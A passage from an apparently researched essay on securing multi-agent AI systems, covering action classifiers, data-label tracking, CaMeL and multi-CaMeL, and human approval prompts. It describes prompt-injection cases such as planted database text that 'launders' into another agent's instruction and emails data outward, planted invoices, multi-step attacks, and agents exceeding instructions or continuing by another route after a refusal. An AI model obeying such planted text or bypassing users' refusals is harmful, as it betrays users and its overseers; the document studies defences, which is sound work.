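*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the work to the model. The system builds a set of rules from tool specifications, harmless tasks and records of past failures, and an automated solver searches each revision of the rules for counterexamples. When an agent proposes an action, the system reduces it to a fixed set of fields and allows it only if it lies within the task's authority and satisfies every rule that applies. The system judges actions one at a time, so the agent can change course during a long task.

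Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier model that judges the actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The surrounding software removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for an action. It also removes tool results, which might contain planted text. The classifier is a kind of mandate check because it has to decide whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action relates to her goal.

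The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Vague instructions are hard for a model to interpret even when no attacker has influenced what it reads.

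Handoffs also complicate this design, because a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates, while it can still compare the new task with the user's own words. It runs the classifier again when the sub-agent returns its results, because the sub-agent may have read something hostile while working, but at that stage the classifier can only add a warning.

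### Tracking untrusted data

A gate can also decide by the origin of the data behind an action. The surrounding software labels each piece of content when it enters the system, and anything produced from several pieces takes all of their labels. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, and an agent produces z from x₁, x₂ and x₃, then:

L(z) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ L(x₃)

The company could then forbid payments to any account number that came from an outside email. This rule would stop the planted $4,800 request however the outsider worded it, even after two agents had paraphrased it, as long as the labels were kept at each handoff.

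*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends this from data to events. A monitor outside the agents records messages, tool calls, results and approvals in a graph that shows which influenced which. The company's rules can refer to anything in the graph, including events in other agents. A rule might allow a payment only if the payment's history contains an approval from the current session. The monitor treats the agents as untrusted and does not rely on them to recognise an attack.

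Labels spread quickly, however. Anything a language model reads can influence what it writes afterwards, so the software has to assume that every input influenced the output. Once the orchestrator has read 40 emails, everything it writes carries the label "outside email". A rule against payments influenced by outside email would then block payment of every genuine invoice in the inbox.

Labels can also miss an outsider's influence. Suppose a program pays account A if an email contains the word "urgent" and account B otherwise, and both account numbers come from the company's own records. Neither number is labeled as coming from outside, but the email's sender decides which account receives the money. Rajani and colleagues found the same weakness in capabilities. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that labels that follow data, but not the choices that depend on it,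 are insufficient for some plans.

### Planning before reading anything untrusted

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models, so that the one that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this division with labels on data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, summarises how it works:

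1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies the tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the extracted value with its labels, and the planning model never sees it.
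5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies.

If the user asks for a summary of her invoices, the planning model writes a program that reads the inbox, has the quarantined model summarise it and returns the summary. The program contains no payment, and CaMeL guarantees that no email can add one. An email can still make the summary false. If the program contains a choice, the email may also determine which branch runs. CaMeL's strict mode labels such choices too.

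CaMeL protects a single agent, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection can fail when several protected agents work together. The researchers protected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent with CaMeL, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address.

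The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

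The weakness is provably general. If a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will make an agent put that text into an instruction for another agent, whose plan then depends on it. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to pass on the results of their tools, which is the usual reason for having several agents.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every handoff into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something derived from a tool's output, so the orchestrator has to write "Send the provided summary to Julie" and attach the summary separately as a value. The notification agent can use the summary, but its planning model can't read it.

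Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacks against each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

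Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents did so through boundary laundering. The zeros in the last column are encouraging, but 949 failed attacks are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 also resisted these attacks without any help.

The guarantee also covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single agent above it, so it would not apply to the two coding assistants that could change each other's configuration files. The current software inherits a gap in CaMeL's tracking of choices, so an instruction could depend on untrusted text without the interpreter detecting it.

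### The cost in completed work

A planner that can't see the documents has to anticipate what they will contain. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reductions were 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with Multi-CaMeL. Most failures occurred because a result required a step that the plan did not include. In some, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program continued anyway.

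The loss can be total. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, compared defences on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, and on AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which outside material often contains instructions the agent needs. These are their results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
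| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ATrust | 79.1% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the five models tested. One of these, Kimi-K2.5, completed 71.7% of them without CaMeL, so a more capable model does not necessarily solve the problem. The reason, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), is that when the right next step depends on untrusted content, a planner cannot choose that step without seeing the content, and letting the planner see it would remove CaMeL's guarantee.

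ATrust, which Zhang and Lu developed, gives up some of the guarantee so that the agent can do more of its work. It begins by trusting only the user's request. A specially trained model then admits the passages that the task needs and leaves out the rest. Attackers can exploit this model's judgement. When Zhang and Lu added a sentence asserting that the sources were trustworthy, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. A planted invoice would be especially difficult to exclude when the task is to pay invoices, because it is relevant to that task.

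The invoice example shows how each kind of check handles an open-ended request. In both columns, an outsider emails a request for $4,800, which is within every limit.

| What the check uses | User asked for a summary | User said "pay what is due" |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed payment limit | Payment runs | Payment runs |
| A policy for this task | Payment stopped | Payment runs |
| A ban on payments influenced by outside email | Payment stopped | Payment stopped, as are genuine invoices sent by email |
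| A plan made before reading the inbox | Payment stopped | Payment runs if the plan is to pay every invoice found |

The second request still requires comparing each invoice with the company's records, which a program outside the agents can do. But someone has to know in advance that the task will involve invoices and that these records determine whether an invoice is genuine. Many open-ended tasks, such as preparing for a board meeting, have no equivalent record of what the user would accept.

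### Harm from permitted steps

A gate that judges each action separately can approve every step of something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. The request is improper only because the file contains raw invoice data and the user said at the start to send only totals.

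Attackers can build such sequences deliberately. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study of attacks spread over several turns. Each prompt on its own was rated less than 2% harmful, but the full sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. In a multi-agent system, different agents may also carry out the steps. If one agent reads the invoices, another writes the file and a third sends it, no single agent's log contains the whole sequence.

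To stop these attacks, the gate needs a record of earlier actions. *Bounded Agents* proposes that the gate check the session's history against rules that forbid certain combinations of actions. A running total could similarly stop an outsider from splitting a large payment into several small ones. The forbidden combinations are hard to list. A system with 13 types of action, as in the experiment by Safin and colleagues, has 13² = 169 ordered pairs and 13³ = 2,197 ordered sequences of three, and most of them are harmless in most tasks. *CaMeLoT* expresses rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

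Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces each file to its sources and compares the effect of the next action with the user's original restriction. They tested it with two small open models.

| | Unsafe actions carried out | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no gate | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama 3.1, gate | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3, no gate | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
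| Qwen3, gate | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

This is a large gain for a small loss of work. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of the session and 30 when they removed the user's restriction, so it needed both.

The monitor also needed a complete record. When some events were missing, it detected 51 of the 80, and only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished because the gate blocked whatever it could not trace. A company that shares work with a partner's agents will often have such gaps. The monitor's success also depended on a clear restriction, "summary totals only", which many users would not think to state.

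### Asking a person to approve

Where rules run out, the system can ask the user, but people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

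The study supported a product decision that Anthropic had an interest in defending, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But reports from real use are consistent with its findings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear. An interview study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), warns software companies against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

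Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
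| Those details, the user's restriction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from arranging them was too uncertain to rely on, since its 95% interval included no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew that reviewing requests was their task and unsafe ones were common. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command during a long session of other work, which is closer to ordinary work and may explain why they did so much worse.

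According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. In a multi-agent system, such a prompt would not show the email that led one agent to request the action from another.

Companies can also ask users for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. But a user who approves the plan "pay all invoices due this week" has not approved any particular invoice, and the agent may find the planted one only after she has stopped watching.

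A refusal can be ambiguous too. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If the user rejects a payment to Northgate, the gate has to record whether she objected to the amount, the account or paying at all. Otherwise the finance agent may send a slightly different request, and she will have another prompt to read.
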